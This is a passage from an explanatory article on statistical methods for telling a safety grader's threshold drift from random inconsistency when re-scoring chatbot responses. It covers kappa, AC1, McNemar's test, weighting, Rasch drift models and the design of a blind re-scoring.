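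Gwet (2008) proposed a coefficient named AC1 in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*. It assumes that raters are sure about some items and effectively guess at random between the two labels on the others. Only these guesses can produce agreement by chance, and they do so half of the time. The guessed items can't be observed, so Gwet estimates their share from how evenly the raters use the two labels. If p is the average fail rate, the estimated share is 4p(1 − p), which is 1 when half of the verdicts are fails and close to 0 when almost none are. Chance agreement is half of that share, 2p(1 − p).

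For Table B, this gives 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095, and AC1 is (0.94 − 0.095) ÷ (1 − 0.095) = 0.93. AC1 estimates how often the grader's verdicts would agree after removing agreement from guesswork. The estimate relies on the assumption that an even mix of labels is a sign of guessing. That seems doubtful for safety grading, where half of the responses might fail because the chatbot violates the criterion half of the time.

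Vach and Gerke also find it counterintuitive that AC1 compares raw agreement with 2p(1 − p), which is the probability that two raters with the same fail rate p would *disagree* if they judged independently. In Table B, this expected disagreement is 0.095, whereas kappa compares raw agreement with the expected agreement, 0.905.

Shankar and Bangdiwala recommend a different coefficient, which Bangdiwala devised to accompany a chart. The chart has one rectangle for each label, with sides equal to the two raters' totals for that label. Inside each rectangle is a dark square whose side is the number of items both raters gave that label. The coefficient is the total area of the squares divided by the total area of the rectangles. For Table B it is (2² + 92²) ÷ (5 × 5 + 95 × 95) = 0.94, which happens to match raw agreement.

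Another approach is to replace the single number with separate agreement figures for fails and passes. Agreement on fails is 2a ÷ (2a + b + c). Table B contains ten fail verdicts, five from each session, and four of them are for responses that failed both times, so agreement on fails is 0.40. Agreement on passes is 2d ÷ (2d + b + c), or 184 ÷ 190 = 0.97. If the grader failed a response in one session, there is a 40% chance that they also failed it in the other, while the equivalent chance for a pass is 97%.

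de Vet, Mokkink and colleagues (2013), in *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen’s κ*, favour this pair of figures because clinicians want to know whether they would reach the same diagnosis if they repeated the assessment. That is also the question in blind re-scoring. The pair describes the dogs' left eyes well too: the two examiners' agreement was 94% for yes and only 22% for no.

### Is a low kappa misleading?

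Gwet objects to how kappa estimates chance agreement. As Moons and Vandervieren explain it, Cohen's formula calculates this from every verdict, as if the raters might have assigned all of them at random. But most of the 92 responses that passed twice in Table B were probably easy to judge, and a grader doesn't need luck to pass a harmless answer about homework twice. Gwet therefore holds that chance agreement should never exceed 0.5. Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017) even suggest in *High Agreement and High Prevalence* that researchers might always use AC1.

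De Vet and colleagues have a different complaint, that kappa is a sound measure of something clinicians don't usually ask about. They compare it to weighing scales that are off by half a kilogram. The scales are fine for adults, who differ in weight by 50 kg or more, but useless for newborns, who range from about 1.5 to 5 kg, because the error is large compared with the differences between babies. Kappa similarly relates a rater's inconsistency to how much the items vary. De Vet and colleagues constructed two tables, modelled on a study of joint damage in X-rays, in which two rheumatologists agree on 38 of 46 patients. Kappa is 0.45 when about 80% of the patients seem to be getting worse and 0.63 when 37% do.

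Vach argued in 2005 that kappa's dependence on prevalence does not matter, and Vach and Gerke maintain that any reasonable measure must depend on prevalence. High agreement is easier to reach when one label dominates, so it should count for less. Moons and Vandervieren quote Kraemer and colleagues, who similarly hold that high reliability is very hard to achieve when the subjects are nearly all alike.

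A grader who scores at random shows what kappa's defenders are worried about. Suppose someone doesn't read the responses, but rolls a twenty-sided die for each one and fails it when the die lands on 1. They can expect 90.5% raw agreement between sessions, a PABAK of 0.81 and an AC1 of about 0.90. Kappa would be about 0, and agreement on fails about 0.05.

A grader's two sessions can even agree less often than chance would predict. If the grader fails five of 100 responses in the first session and five different ones in the second, kappa is −0.05 and AC1 is 0.89. Shankar and Bangdiwala use this table as an example of the paradox, and they consider it a strength of AC1 that it stays close to the raw agreement of 90%. But a safety grader's job is to find the responses that violate a criterion, and the high AC1 obscures the fact that this grader never failed the same response twice.

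Verbal labels make the problem worse. Landis and Koch proposed a widely used scale on which a kappa from 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair" and one above 0.80 is "almost perfect". The grader in Table B is "fair" by kappa and "almost perfect" by AC1 on that scale. *A validation study of the 30-day questionnaire*, which checked the data in a Norwegian register of tonsil operations, applied the same labels to both coefficients and relied on AC1 and raw agreement where the coefficients differed. Vach and Gerke object strongly to applying kappa's labels to AC1, and *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* also calls it inappropriate. The labels were arbitrary even for kappa, as Landis and Koch acknowledged.

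Part of the dispute comes from treating kappa as a property of the grader alone. A hypothetical grader gives the right verdict on 95% of bad responses and 95% of acceptable ones, and their mistakes in one session are independent of those in the other. In this example, only the share of bad responses changes.

| Share of responses that are bad | Raw agreement | Kappa | AC1 | Agreement on fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
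| 50% | 90.5% | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| 5% | 90.5% | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| 1% | 90.5% | 0.14 | 0.89 | 0.19 |

Critics of kappa can argue that its fall from 0.81 to 0.14 is unfair, because the grader is equally skilled in every row. Defenders can reply that when 1% of the responses are bad, about 84% of this grader's fails are mistakes about acceptable responses, and most of those mistakes won't recur when the responses are re-scored. Anyone who relied on the fails would be badly misled, and the low kappa is a partial warning of that.

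Both points are correct, and which one matters depends on the use. Kappa is a bad way to compare graders who worked on different chatbots, because the grader with the safer chatbot will tend to get the lower kappa. But when kappa is low and AC1 is high, only kappa is informative about whether one grader can reliably pick out rare violations. De Vet and colleagues themselves accept that a relative measure like kappa is appropriate for screening, where the aim is to find the few abnormal cases in a large population, and grading a near-saturated safety criterion seems much like screening.

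The critics are right that kappa can be unstable when there are few fails. If one of the three responses in Table B that went from fail to pass had failed again, kappa would have been 0.52 instead of 0.37. The same change in Table A would have moved kappa from 0.88 to 0.90. With as few fails as in Table B, any statistic that depends on them needs a confidence interval, a range that allows for luck in which responses were sampled.

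### Tables B and C look the same

None of this helps an evaluator determine whether a grader has become more lenient. The table lists every agreement score for all three re-scorings.

| | Table A | Table B | Table C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 94% | 94% | 94% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.88 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Scott's pi | 0.88 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| PABAK | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
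| Bangdiwala's coefficient | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Agreement on fails | 0.94 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Agreement on passes | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Raw agreement, PABAK and the two category scores depend on b and c only through their sum, which is six in both Table B and Table C. Scott's pi and AC1 use the average fail rate, which is 5% in both. Kappa and Bangdiwala's coefficient use each session's fail rate separately, which makes them very slightly higher for Table C.

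In Table B, two of the five fails from each session recurred in the other. In Table C, only two of the eight first-session fails recurred, while both second-session fails had been fails before. Agreement on fails is 0.40 for both tables because it uses the average number of fails per session, which hides this large difference. The bias index is 0 for Table B and 0.06 for Table C, but it measures the change in the fail rate, not agreement, and a test is needed to tell whether six changes in one direction are more than luck. All eight agreement scores are nearly the same for a grader who made three slips each way and one who let six failing responses through.

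## How can a shifted threshold be told apart from random inconsistency?

An evaluator can tell a shifted threshold from random inconsistency by counting the changed verdicts in each direction. Random inconsistency turns roughly as many fails into passes as passes into fails, while a shifted threshold changes verdicts mostly in one direction. In Table B, three verdicts changed each way. In Table C, all six went from fail to pass, and random inconsistency alone would produce such a one-sided split about 3% of the time. The count can still be misleading if few verdicts changed or if the evaluator re-scored mostly fails.

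### A simple model of the grader

Suppose that each response has a severity, meaning how badly it violates the criterion. The grader perceives this severity with some error, which varies from session to session:

perceived severity = severity + error

The grader fails a response if they perceive its severity to be above a threshold. In this model, random inconsistency is error in the perceived severity, and drift is a shift in the threshold.

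*A Bayesian hierarchical latent trait model for estimating rater bias and reliability* (Zupanc and Štrumbelj, 2018) uses a similar model for exam essays. An essay's perceived quality is its true quality plus the rater's bias plus random noise, and the rater reports it as a whole number of points. In pass/fail grading, a bias has the same effect as a moved threshold. A grader who sees every response as slightly milder gives the same verdicts as one who has raised the threshold by that amount.

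If perceived severity follows a bell curve, 8% of responses fail at a threshold 1.41 standard deviations above the average, and 2% fail at 2.05. A grader who makes no errors and moves the threshold from 1.41 to 2.05 produces exactly Table C. The two responses above 2.05 fail both times, the six between the thresholds go from fail to pass, and the other 92 pass both times, because raising the threshold without error cannot turn a pass into a fail.

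Table B can't arise this way. The grader failed 5% of responses in both sessions, which puts the threshold at about 1.64 each time. Without error, the same five responses would have failed both times, but only two did. The tetrachoric correlation, which measures how much error this takes, is the correlation between perceived severities in the two sessions that would produce the table if severity followed a bell curve in each. For Table B it is about 0.71. If the error is equally large in both sessions, about 71% of the variation in perceived severity comes from the responses and the other 29% is error.

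For Table A, the tetrachoric correlation is 0.98, so error makes up only about 2% of the variation. The graders in Tables A and B each changed six verdicts, but the one in Table A is much steadier. When half of the responses fail, the threshold is in the middle of the curve, where many responses are close to it and a small error can change some verdicts. Few responses are close to a threshold that only 5% exceed, so changing six verdicts there takes a much larger error.

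These figures depend on the model, and the tables can't confirm that model because two thresholds and a correlation can reproduce almost any two-by-two table. Reading the responses whose scores changed is a better check. If only the threshold moved, the mildest fails would become passes first. If the six responses in Table C include one of the worst in the sample, or if all six mention a hotline number, the grader has probably changed how they read the criterion.

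### Testing the direction of the changes

McNemar's test checks whether b and c differ by more than chance would explain. According to course notes from the University of Minnesota, the difference between the two sessions' rates depends only on b and c, so the test ignores responses that got the same verdict twice. If neither the threshold nor the size of the error has changed, each response whose verdict changed is equally likely to have changed in either direction.

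In the exact version of the test, the p-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one. For Table C, this is the probability that six coin tosses all land the same way, which is 2 × (1/2)⁶ = 0.031. Table B's three-three split is as even as possible, so its p-value is 1.

A p-value of 1 doesn't prove that the threshold stayed still. When three of six changes are toward passing, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying share runs from 12% to 88%. Table C's result is also fragile, because if one of the 92 passes had become a fail, the split would have been six to one and the p-value 0.125. With only five discordant items, the test can't reach the usual 0.05 level, since even five changes in the same direction give a p-value of 0.0625.

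The p-value also doesn't measure how large the change was. Six changes from fail to pass and none the other way give 0.031 whether the grader re-scored 100 responses or 10,000. To show the size, an evaluator can split the disagreement into two parts. Pontius, in *Categorical variable versus categorical variable*, divides the disagreement in a square table into quantity, exchange and shift. For pass/fail verdicts, only the first two can occur:

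net change (quantity) = |b − c| ÷ n

exchange = 2 × the smaller of b and c ÷ n

Here n is the number of re-scored responses. Net change is the size of the bias index, which is the gap between the two fail rates. Exchange is the disagreement that cancels out because changes from pass to fail are matched by changes from fail to pass.

| | Table A | Table B | Table C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail to pass, pass to fail | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 6, 0 |
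| Net change | 0% | 0% | 6% |
| Exchange | 6% | 6% | 0% |
| McNemar's exact p-value | 1 | 1 | 0.031 |
| Kappa | 0.88 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Highest kappa possible with these fail rates | 1 | 1 | 0.38 |

Net change corresponds only approximately to drift, and exchange to noise. Noise can produce a net change by chance, and a grader who drifts while also making errors will produce some exchange.

Kappa's shortfall from 1 splits in the same way:

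1 − kappa = (net change + exchange) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The fail rates determine the net change, so for given fail rates kappa is highest when exchange is zero. Table C has no exchange, so its kappa is as high as its fail rates allow. Table B's kappa is below its maximum only because of exchange. Comparing kappa with its maximum distinguishes the two tables, which kappa alone can't do.

However, this comparison is as fragile as the p-value. One extra change from pass to fail in Table C would reduce kappa from 100% of its maximum to 64%. If an evaluator reports b and c, readers can see the direction of the changes without kappa.

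A single agreement figure doesn't show whether the changed grades moved mostly in one direction. In the medical study *Inter- and Intra-Rater Reliability of a Standardized Infrared Thermographic Cellulite Severity Classification*, five raters graded the same scans in two rounds. Their two grades matched in 325 of 390 cases (83%). Of the other 65 grades, they lowered 49 and raised 16. One rater changed 26 of 78 grades, 21 of them downward, and McNemar's exact test on that rater's grades alone gives a p-value of about 0.002. All five had the same training, and the researchers couldn't determine why this rater differed because they hadn't kept the raters' intermediate measurements.

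### More than two labels

When a rubric allows "partial" or uses a scale, the simplest check for drift is the average difference between the second score and the first. In *Evaluation of arthroscopy and macroscopic scoring*, raters scored images of joints twice. Their two scores matched about 70% of the time and almost never differed by more than one step. The sum of the differences still showed drift, even though the raters had calibrated themselves on jointly scored images immediately before each session.

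A grader's average score can stay the same even though they are using the rubric differently. This would happen if they stopped using "partial" and moved half of those responses to pass and half to fail. The Stuart-Maxwell test, also known as Stuart's Q, extends McNemar's test to compare how often the grader used each label in the two sessions. Sgammato and Donoghue (2017), in *On the Performance of the Marginal Homogeneity Test to Detect Rater Drift*, found that a paired t-test on the average had little power to detect such balanced changes, whereas Stuart's Q detected them well.

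A grader's total for each label can stay the same even when the changes between labels follow a pattern. For example, one response may go from fail to partial, another from partial to pass and a third from pass to fail, without any two labels simply swapping. Pontius calls this component "shift", but it has nothing to do with a shifted threshold. Bowker's test can detect such patterns if they occur often enough, because it compares the two directions of change for every pair of labels.

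Svensson's method measures systematic and random disagreement separately. *A RELIABLE AND VALID ASSESSMENT OF UPPER LIMB MOVEMENT QUALITY AFTER STROKE* applies it to raters who judged how stroke patients moved while drinking. One rater's smoothness scores shifted systematically between two sessions, with negligible random disagreement. Smoothness also had one of the two lowest agreement scores, so someone who saw only those scores might have blamed random error.

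### Why near-saturated criteria hide drift

The same shift in the threshold changes far fewer verdicts when almost everything passes. Suppose the grader becomes more lenient by 0.25 standard deviations and makes no errors.

| | Fail rate before | Fail rate after | Changed verdicts per 100 responses | Share of fails lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Criterion that half of the responses fail** | 50% | 40% | 10 | One fifth |
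| **Near-saturated criterion** | 5% | 2.9% | 2 | Two fifths |

Ten changes in one direction give a p-value of 0.002, while two give 0.5. So an evaluator who re-scores 100 responses would almost certainly notice the drift on the first criterion and miss it on the second, even though the drift there removes a larger share of the fails.

Noise makes this worse. If the grader also made errors as large as those in Table B, the evaluator could expect three or four changes toward passing and one or two toward failing. No test could distinguish that split from chance. Table C gives a significant result only because its threshold moved by a large amount, 0.65 standard deviations, which would cut a 50% fail rate to 26%.

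Drift on a criterion with a more even mix of verdicts may not reflect a change in the grader's general leniency. In a study of essay marking, Zupanc and Štrumbelj found that raters who were lenient about syntax tended to be lenient about style too, but leniency about content was mostly unrelated or negatively related to leniency about language. A grader could therefore hold steady on a criterion that responses often fail and still drift on one they rarely fail.

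When a criterion is nearly saturated, the fail rate can also change because the amount of error changed, even if the threshold didn't, and McNemar's test can't tell these two causes apart. In the model of Table B, some of the 5% that fail are milder responses that error has pushed over the threshold. If the grader made no errors in the second session but kept the same threshold, the fail rate would drop to about 2.5%. If the variance of the error doubled, it would rise to 7.4%. A grader can therefore look more lenient after becoming more careful, or stricter after becoming careless. This doesn't happen when half of the responses fail, because error then pushes as many responses below the threshold as above it.

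### False drift from the choice of responses

Evaluators are also tempted to re-score mainly the fails when nearly every response passes a criterion, since the passes seem uninformative. Suppose an evaluator re-scores only the five responses that failed in the first session of Table B. Two fail again and three pass. Because all five failed the first time, scores can only change from fail to pass, so the noise in Table B now looks like leniency.

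The cause is regression to the mean, which probably also lowered the Estonian annotators' agreement with their own earlier scores. Some responses failed only because error made them look worse, and that error doesn't carry over to the second session. In the model of Table B, the responses that failed in the first session have an average perceived severity of 2.06 standard deviations in that session but 1.46 in the second, which is below the threshold of 1.64.

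Re-scoring equal numbers of fails and passes doesn't fix this. A set of 1,000 responses in the proportions of Table B would have 50 fails and 950 passes from the first session. An evaluator who re-scores all 50 fails and a random 50 passes can expect about 30 changes from fail to pass, but only one or two from pass to fail. McNemar's test would then indicate leniency with a p-value below one in a million, although the threshold never moved.

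Donoghue and Sgammato (2025) studied this problem with a large simulation at ETS, a testing organization, in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*. When the re-scored sample contained equal numbers of each score, the paired t-test's false-alarm rate was "grossly inflated", and Stuart's Q had the same fault. Both worked properly when the sample had the same mix of first-session scores as the full set.

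A biased sample can also hide real drift. An evaluator who re-scored only the 92 responses that passed in the first session of Table C would find no changes.

The mix of re-scored responses also affects agreement scores. In *Properties of Three Statistics Used to Monitor the Quality of Constructed-Response Scoring*, McClellan, Donoghue and Gladkova (2023) give three examples that differ only in this mix. In each, a response that scored 1 the first time has a 90% chance of scoring 1 again, and a response that scored 0 has a 60% chance of scoring 0 again.

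| Share of re-scored responses that first scored 1 | Kappa |
|---|---|
| 70% | 0.525 |
| 80% | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.41 |

The odds ratio (ad ÷ bc) is 13.5 in all three examples because it doesn't depend on which first-session scores the evaluator selected. But it measures how strongly the two sessions' verdicts are associated, so it doesn't show which way a grader has drifted.

There are still good reasons to re-score extra fails. Donoghue and Sgammato note that the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a large American testing programme, deliberately includes more responses with rare scores to diagnose errors in how raters apply the rubric. An evaluator who does the same can correct for the extra fails by weighting. In the example of 1,000 responses, each re-scored pass represents 19 passes, so the one or two changes from pass to fail represent about 30, which balances the 30 changes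 from fail to pass. The weighted estimate is less precise, though, because it multiplies a very small count by 19.

Donoghue and Sgammato recommend comparing the later re-scores with second scores from the original occasion. In a safety evaluation, evaluators would have the responses that failed in April re-scored that month and again in June, then compare the share that passed each time. If 60% passed both times, noise explains the changes and there is no sign of drift. In the simulations, this method kept the average false-alarm rate at about 2% or less, whichever responses were re-scored. The method is harder to use with one grader, who may remember the original verdicts when re-scoring in April. The April re-scores would then look too consistent, so June's ordinary noise could again look like leniency.

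### More than two sessions

With many sessions, comparing every pair of them quickly becomes unwieldy. A many-facet Rasch model analyses all the scores together. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies one to people and language models that rate summaries. For pass/fail verdicts, the formula is:

log(probability of a pass ÷ probability of a fail) = quality of the response − strictness of the grader − difficulty of the criterion

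Researchers usually call the grader's strictness "severity", which is easy to confuse with the severity of a response. If strictness drops by 0.5 logits, a 50% chance of passing rises to 62%, and a 95% chance rises to 97%.

*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) used this kind of model to compare 12 language models that marked the same essays repeatedly. It also tested for "silent drift" between model versions, where strictness changes but agreement doesn't. In four of five comparisons, agreement changed along with strictness. Drift may therefore often come with falling agreement, but noise also lowers agreement, so a fall alone can't show which of the two caused it.

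Researchers track drift by estimating each rater's strictness separately for each session. In *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift*, Uto (2022) points out that earlier models treated these estimates as unrelated, although a rater who is strict on Monday will probably be strict on Tuesday. Uto's model links them in a Markov chain, drawing a rater's strictness in one session from a bell curve centred on the previous session's value. The curve's spread differs by rater and is small for a steady rater and large for an erratic one.

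In simulations, the chain reduced the average error in the strictness estimates from 0.24 to 0.17 when every rater scored every essay, and from 0.40 to 0.28 when only two raters scored each essay. The chain helps more when data are scarce because each day's estimate also uses data from the surrounding days.

Uto also tested the model on 134 essays by Japanese university students. Ten raters scored all of them over four days, a quarter each day in random order. Another five raters did the same, but with instructions to behave in a particular way, such as gradually becoming stricter. The table gives the estimates for six raters, on a scale where essay quality has a standard deviation of roughly 1.

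| Rater | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 9 | −0.71 | −0.71 | −0.68 | −0.72 | 0.10 |
| Rater 6 | 0.44 | 0.15 | −0.02 | 0.05 | 0.26 |
| Rater 4 | −0.58 | −0.94 | −0.56 | −0.36 | 0.37 |
| Rater 11, told to become stricter | −1.19 | −1.06 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| Rater 12, told to become more lenient | 0.73 | 0.32 | 0.19 | −0.03 | 0.33 |
| Rater 13, told to alternate | −0.35 | 0.16 | −0.68 | 0.17 | 0.72 |

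The model recovered the behaviour that the instructions asked for. It also found drift among the ordinary raters, including Rater 6, who became more lenient over the first three days. An evaluator needs the daily estimates to see the direction of change, because the spread alone doesn't show it. The spread is slightly smaller for Rater 12, who became steadily more lenient, than for Rater 4, who went up and down.

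The results also depend partly on what the analyst assumes about drift in advance. When Uto simulated sparse data and assumed that drift was very rare, the model made real changes look too small. When he assumed that large drift was common, steady raters appeared to fluctuate.

### Why one grader needs repeated responses

None of Uto's raters scored an essay twice, but the model could still detect drift because the other raters had scored the same essays. If Rater 6 gave higher scores than usual to essays that everyone else considered average, Rater 6 had probably become more lenient.

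With a single grader, no such comparison is possible. If the grader fails 8% of new responses in April and 2% of different ones in June, either the chatbot improved or the grader became more lenient. The Rasch formula can't separate these explanations because it contains only the difference between quality and strictness. If June's responses were all better by 0.5 and the grader stricter by 0.5, every probability would stay the same. Zupanc and Štrumbelj describe the same problem in essay grading and note that a model like theirs needs at least some essays to have two or more scores.

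Scoring the same responses in both sessions solves this problem, because their quality doesn't change and so cancels out, leaving only the change in strictness. In the pass/fail Rasch model, the estimated drop in strictness between two sessions is the natural logarithm of b ÷ c. The estimate is ln(3 ÷ 3) = 0 for Table B. It is infinite for Table C because c is zero, which is another sign of how little we can learn from six changes about the size of a shift.

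Random assignment is a partial substitute. Uto (2020), in *Accuracy of performance-test linking based on a many-facet Rasch model*, notes that separate rounds of scoring don't need shared items or raters if the distributions of quality, difficulty and strictness are the same in each. So an evaluator could collect all the responses first, divide them randomly between sessions, and compare the fail rates. If the rates differ by more than chance would explain, that suggests drift.

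Comparing scores on different sets of responses is less sensitive than re-scoring the same set. If the grader failed eight of 100 responses in one session and two of a different 100 in the next, Fisher's exact test, which compares two separate groups, would give a p-value of 0.10, compared with 0.031 for Table C. The comparison also provides no estimate of noise. It can't show whether the grader has changed if the April and June responses come from different versions of a chatbot, which is when an evaluator most needs to know.

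Zupanc and Štrumbelj analysed 38,910 essays from five years of Slovenia's school-leaving exam, each scored by two of 221 raters. A single rater's score was typically about three points from the essay's true quality on a 50-point scale, and correcting for the rater's bias only reduced this to two, so noise mattered more than bias. The study found no discernible change in bias as raters gained years of experience, but even a study with hundreds of raters can miss drift that they all share.

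That is decent evidence that raters didn't become more or less biased relative to their colleagues. But the model fixes the average bias across raters at zero, and the researchers fitted it to each year separately. If all the raters had become more lenient together, the model would have attributed the higher scores to better essays.

### What reference labels add

Sometimes an evaluator has reference labels, which are trusted verdicts on what each response deserves. Signal detection theory then offers a more direct way to separate a moved threshold from worse judgment. It uses the share of bad responses that the grader fails, known as the hit rate, and the share of acceptable responses that the grader fails, known as the false-alarm rate. The function z converts each share into standard deviations on a bell curve:

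sensitivity = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

threshold = −[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)] ÷ 2

Sensitivity measures how well the grader distinguishes bad responses from acceptable ones. The threshold is 0 when the grader is as likely to pass a bad response as to fail an acceptable one, and positive when they lean toward passing. In an invented example, the grader catches 90% of bad responses in the first session and 80% in the second. Their sensitivity may have fallen, or their threshold may have risen.

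| | Bad responses failed | Acceptable responses failed | Sensitivity | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First session** | 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 0 |
| **Second session, if the grader is more lenient** | 80% | 4% | 2.59 | 0.45 |
| **Second session, if the grader is noisier** | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0 |

A lenient grader misses more bad responses but also makes fewer false alarms, so sensitivity barely changes. A noisier grader makes more of both errors, so sensitivity falls. The same calculation can identify a grader who fails fewer responses because they have become more careful, since their sensitivity rises.

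Reference labels can also show which session's scores were more accurate. If the six responses that changed in Table C were acceptable, the grader was too strict in the first session and the move toward leniency was an improvement. Blind re-scoring alone can't show whether the grader has improved or started to miss violations.

Few evaluations have such labels, and near-saturated criteria need a lot of them. With only five bad responses, the hit rate changes in steps of 20 percentage points. Park's *Rater Drift in Constructed Response Scoring via Latent Class Signal Detection Theory* uses a version of the theory that treats the correct category as unknown and infers it from the raters' scores. That works when several raters score the same items. A lone grader's earlier verdicts can't replace reference labels, because any mistakes in them would be treated as correct.

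## How should a blind re-scoring be designed, and how many items does it need?

In a well-designed blind re-scoring, the grader scores a random sample of old responses again, under the same rubric, without knowing which responses are old. The number needed depends mainly on how often responses fail. If half the responses fail a criterion, about 40 are usually enough to detect a threshold shift as large as the one in Table C. If 5% fail, detecting the same shift takes about 250 responses, and detecting a smaller one can take nearly 1,000.

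### The procedure, step by step

The evaluator starts by freezing the rubric, because the effect of changing a rule can be mistaken for a change in the grader. For example, in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026), Im and a colleague judged 120 conversations from tau2-bench, a benchmark where AI agents handle customer-service requests for a simulated airline and shop. They judged whether the agent had handled each request correctly, followed company policy, and changed the database only when it should have. They practised on one conversation from outside the sample before Im froze the rubric.

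The two annotators agreed poorly about policy compliance, so they held one meeting to align their criteria, as Im had planned. They adopted a new rule that an agent complies with the policy if it corrects its own mistake before the conversation ends. Both annotators then judged more conversations compliant. Anyone comparing either annotator's two rounds might have attributed the increase to leniency drift rather than to the more lenient rule.

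If a rubric changes, the grader should rescore every response on the affected criterion. Im and the colleague judged policy compliance again for all 120 conversations, including those they had agreed on. Otherwise some verdicts would have followed the old rule and some the new one.

The next step is to draw a random sample, preferably with a script, either from all the responses or within each of several groups. Random sampling prevents the false drift that appears when an evaluator re-scores mostly responses they originally failed. It also stops the evaluator from picking responses they remember, which are likely to be unusual.

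The evaluator hides the earlier scores and anything that reveals which model or session a response came from. A grader who knows a response came from a newer model with a good safety record may give it the benefit of the doubt. Im's annotation packets left out the model, the experimental condition and the verdicts of all the automated evaluators, and the annotators did not see the file that linked the packets to the original records. People who grade alone can't easily hide this information from themselves, so someone else should prepare the sample.

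The grader also needs to see the same text both times. If a response were complete in April but truncated in June, the verdict might change even if the grader's standards had not. Before labelling began, Im regenerated every packet because the software had cut off some of the agents' longer tool outputs.

Next, the evaluator shuffles the repeats among new responses so the grader can't single them out for extra care. The order should be random, because tiredness could affect every repeat if they all came last. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), the American testing programme, also shows scorers one answer at a time and doesn't let them look up anything else the pupil wrote, according to NCES, the federal agency for education statistics. This makes a good impression of one answer less likely to influence the score for another of the same pupil's answers.

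The interval between sessions has to be long enough for the grader to forget their verdicts. But if it is too long, the grader may have learned more about the subject or started using a revised rubric, making it hard to say why a verdict changed. The two weeks that Abercrombie and colleagues allowed seem a reasonable minimum. If the aim is to compare April's fail rate with June's, though, the grader should re-score April's responses during June's session, because drift between the two sessions would affect the comparison.

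The evaluator should also decide which statistics to report before the second session, so that they can't choose whichever looks best afterwards. Im, for example, committed in advance to reporting both kappa and Gwet's AC1.

| | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa | Gwet's AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Request handled correctly** | 0.842 | 0.686 | 0.685 |
| **Database changed only when it should be** | 0.750 | 0.477 | 0.526 |
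| **Policy followed, before the meeting** | 0.650 | 0.317 | 0.315 |
| **Policy followed, after the meeting** | 0.742 | 0.306 | 0.595 |

On policy, AC1 nearly doubled after the meeting, while kappa fell slightly. Both annotators had started to answer "compliant" more often, which raised the chance agreement in the kappa formula from about 0.49 to 0.63. Someone who chose a statistic after seeing these results could have presented the meeting as a success or as a failure.

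The evaluator should fix the number of rounds in advance too. Im's procedure allowed one recalibration, whatever the result. Annotators who keep meeting and re-scoring until their agreement is high enough will probably succeed eventually, partly through luck and partly because they remember what they discussed.

Memory may explain part of the improvement in agreement that *SciEval* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports. Two researchers scored 29 school science lessons from 0 to 3 on 13 criteria. At first, they agreed on 60.6% of scores, with a kappa of 0.227. They then met twice to discuss their disagreements, revised their scores, and scored the same lessons again. Agreement rose to 89.7% and kappa to 0.724, but they had just discussed the difficult cases in those lessons.

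In a later, more convincing check, both researchers independently scored the same 24 lessons during the main round of 221, with 95% agreement and a kappa of 0.858. Li and colleagues conclude that the decision rules stayed stable, but two people whose standards drifted in the same direction would still agree. Both also took their scores from the same published reviews of the lesson materials, which must have made agreement easier. The timing is still worth copying. A lone grader could re-score a few earlier items in every batch instead of waiting until the end.

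Finally, the evaluator keeps both sets of scores. If the second set overwrites the first, nobody can count how many verdicts changed in each direction. The two tau2-bench annotators settled 80 disputed judgements in a final meeting, but Im also kept their original answers, which made it possible to repeat the analysis using only the judgements they had agreed on independently. The main conclusions held, but the ranking of the automated evaluators on policy compliance changed.

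### When fails are rare

If the fail rate is 5%, a random sample of 100 responses contains only about five fails. An evaluator who wants to know whether the grader's fails can be trusted may prefer to re-score every fail and a random share of the passes. The evaluator must then weight each group by the number of responses in it divided by the number re-scored.

Suppose a grader failed 50 of 1,000 responses in the first session. They re-score all 50 fails and 190 of the 950 passes, and they are as inconsistent as the grader in Table B.

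| First verdict | Responses | Re-scored | Verdicts that changed | Weight | Estimated changes in the full set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fail** | 50 | 50 | 30 | 1 | 30 |
| **Pass** | 950 | 190 | 6 | 5 | 30 |

Without weights, the score changes falsely suggest a drift toward leniency, raw agreement is 85%, and kappa is 0.45. With weights, the changes balance, raw agreement is 94%, and kappa is 0.37, as in Table B.

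An evaluator shouldn't run McNemar's test on the weighted counts, because the test would treat the 30 estimated changes from pass to fail as separate observations, although only six were actually observed. Donoghue, McClellan and Hess (2022), in *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time*, make a similar point about re-scored exam answers. Reweighting corrects the expected value of each statistic, but the usual significance tests may still be wrong.

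The evaluator can instead calculate the uncertainty for each group separately and then combine the two. In this example, the estimated net change is zero, with a 95% margin of about 25 responses in either direction. The grader's fail rate on the full set in the second session could therefore be from about 2.5% to 7.5%.

Re-scoring all the fails helps only slightly with detecting drift. If the grader had re-scored 240 random responses and the evaluator had weighted them in the same way, the margin would have been about 26 instead of 25. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the passes, because each change among them counts five times. The extra fails are much more useful for estimating how often a fail recurs. That estimate is 40%, with a margin of 14 percentage points, but it would have a margin of about 28 points if it relied on only the dozen or so fails in the random sample.

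Another reason to include more of a rare score, according to McClellan and colleagues, is that it may become more common. If few pupils got top marks the first time but many do later, a proportional sample of old answers contains too little evidence about how raters award top marks. The equivalent in a safety evaluation would be a new chatbot that fails much more often than the old one.

### How school tests check for changed standards

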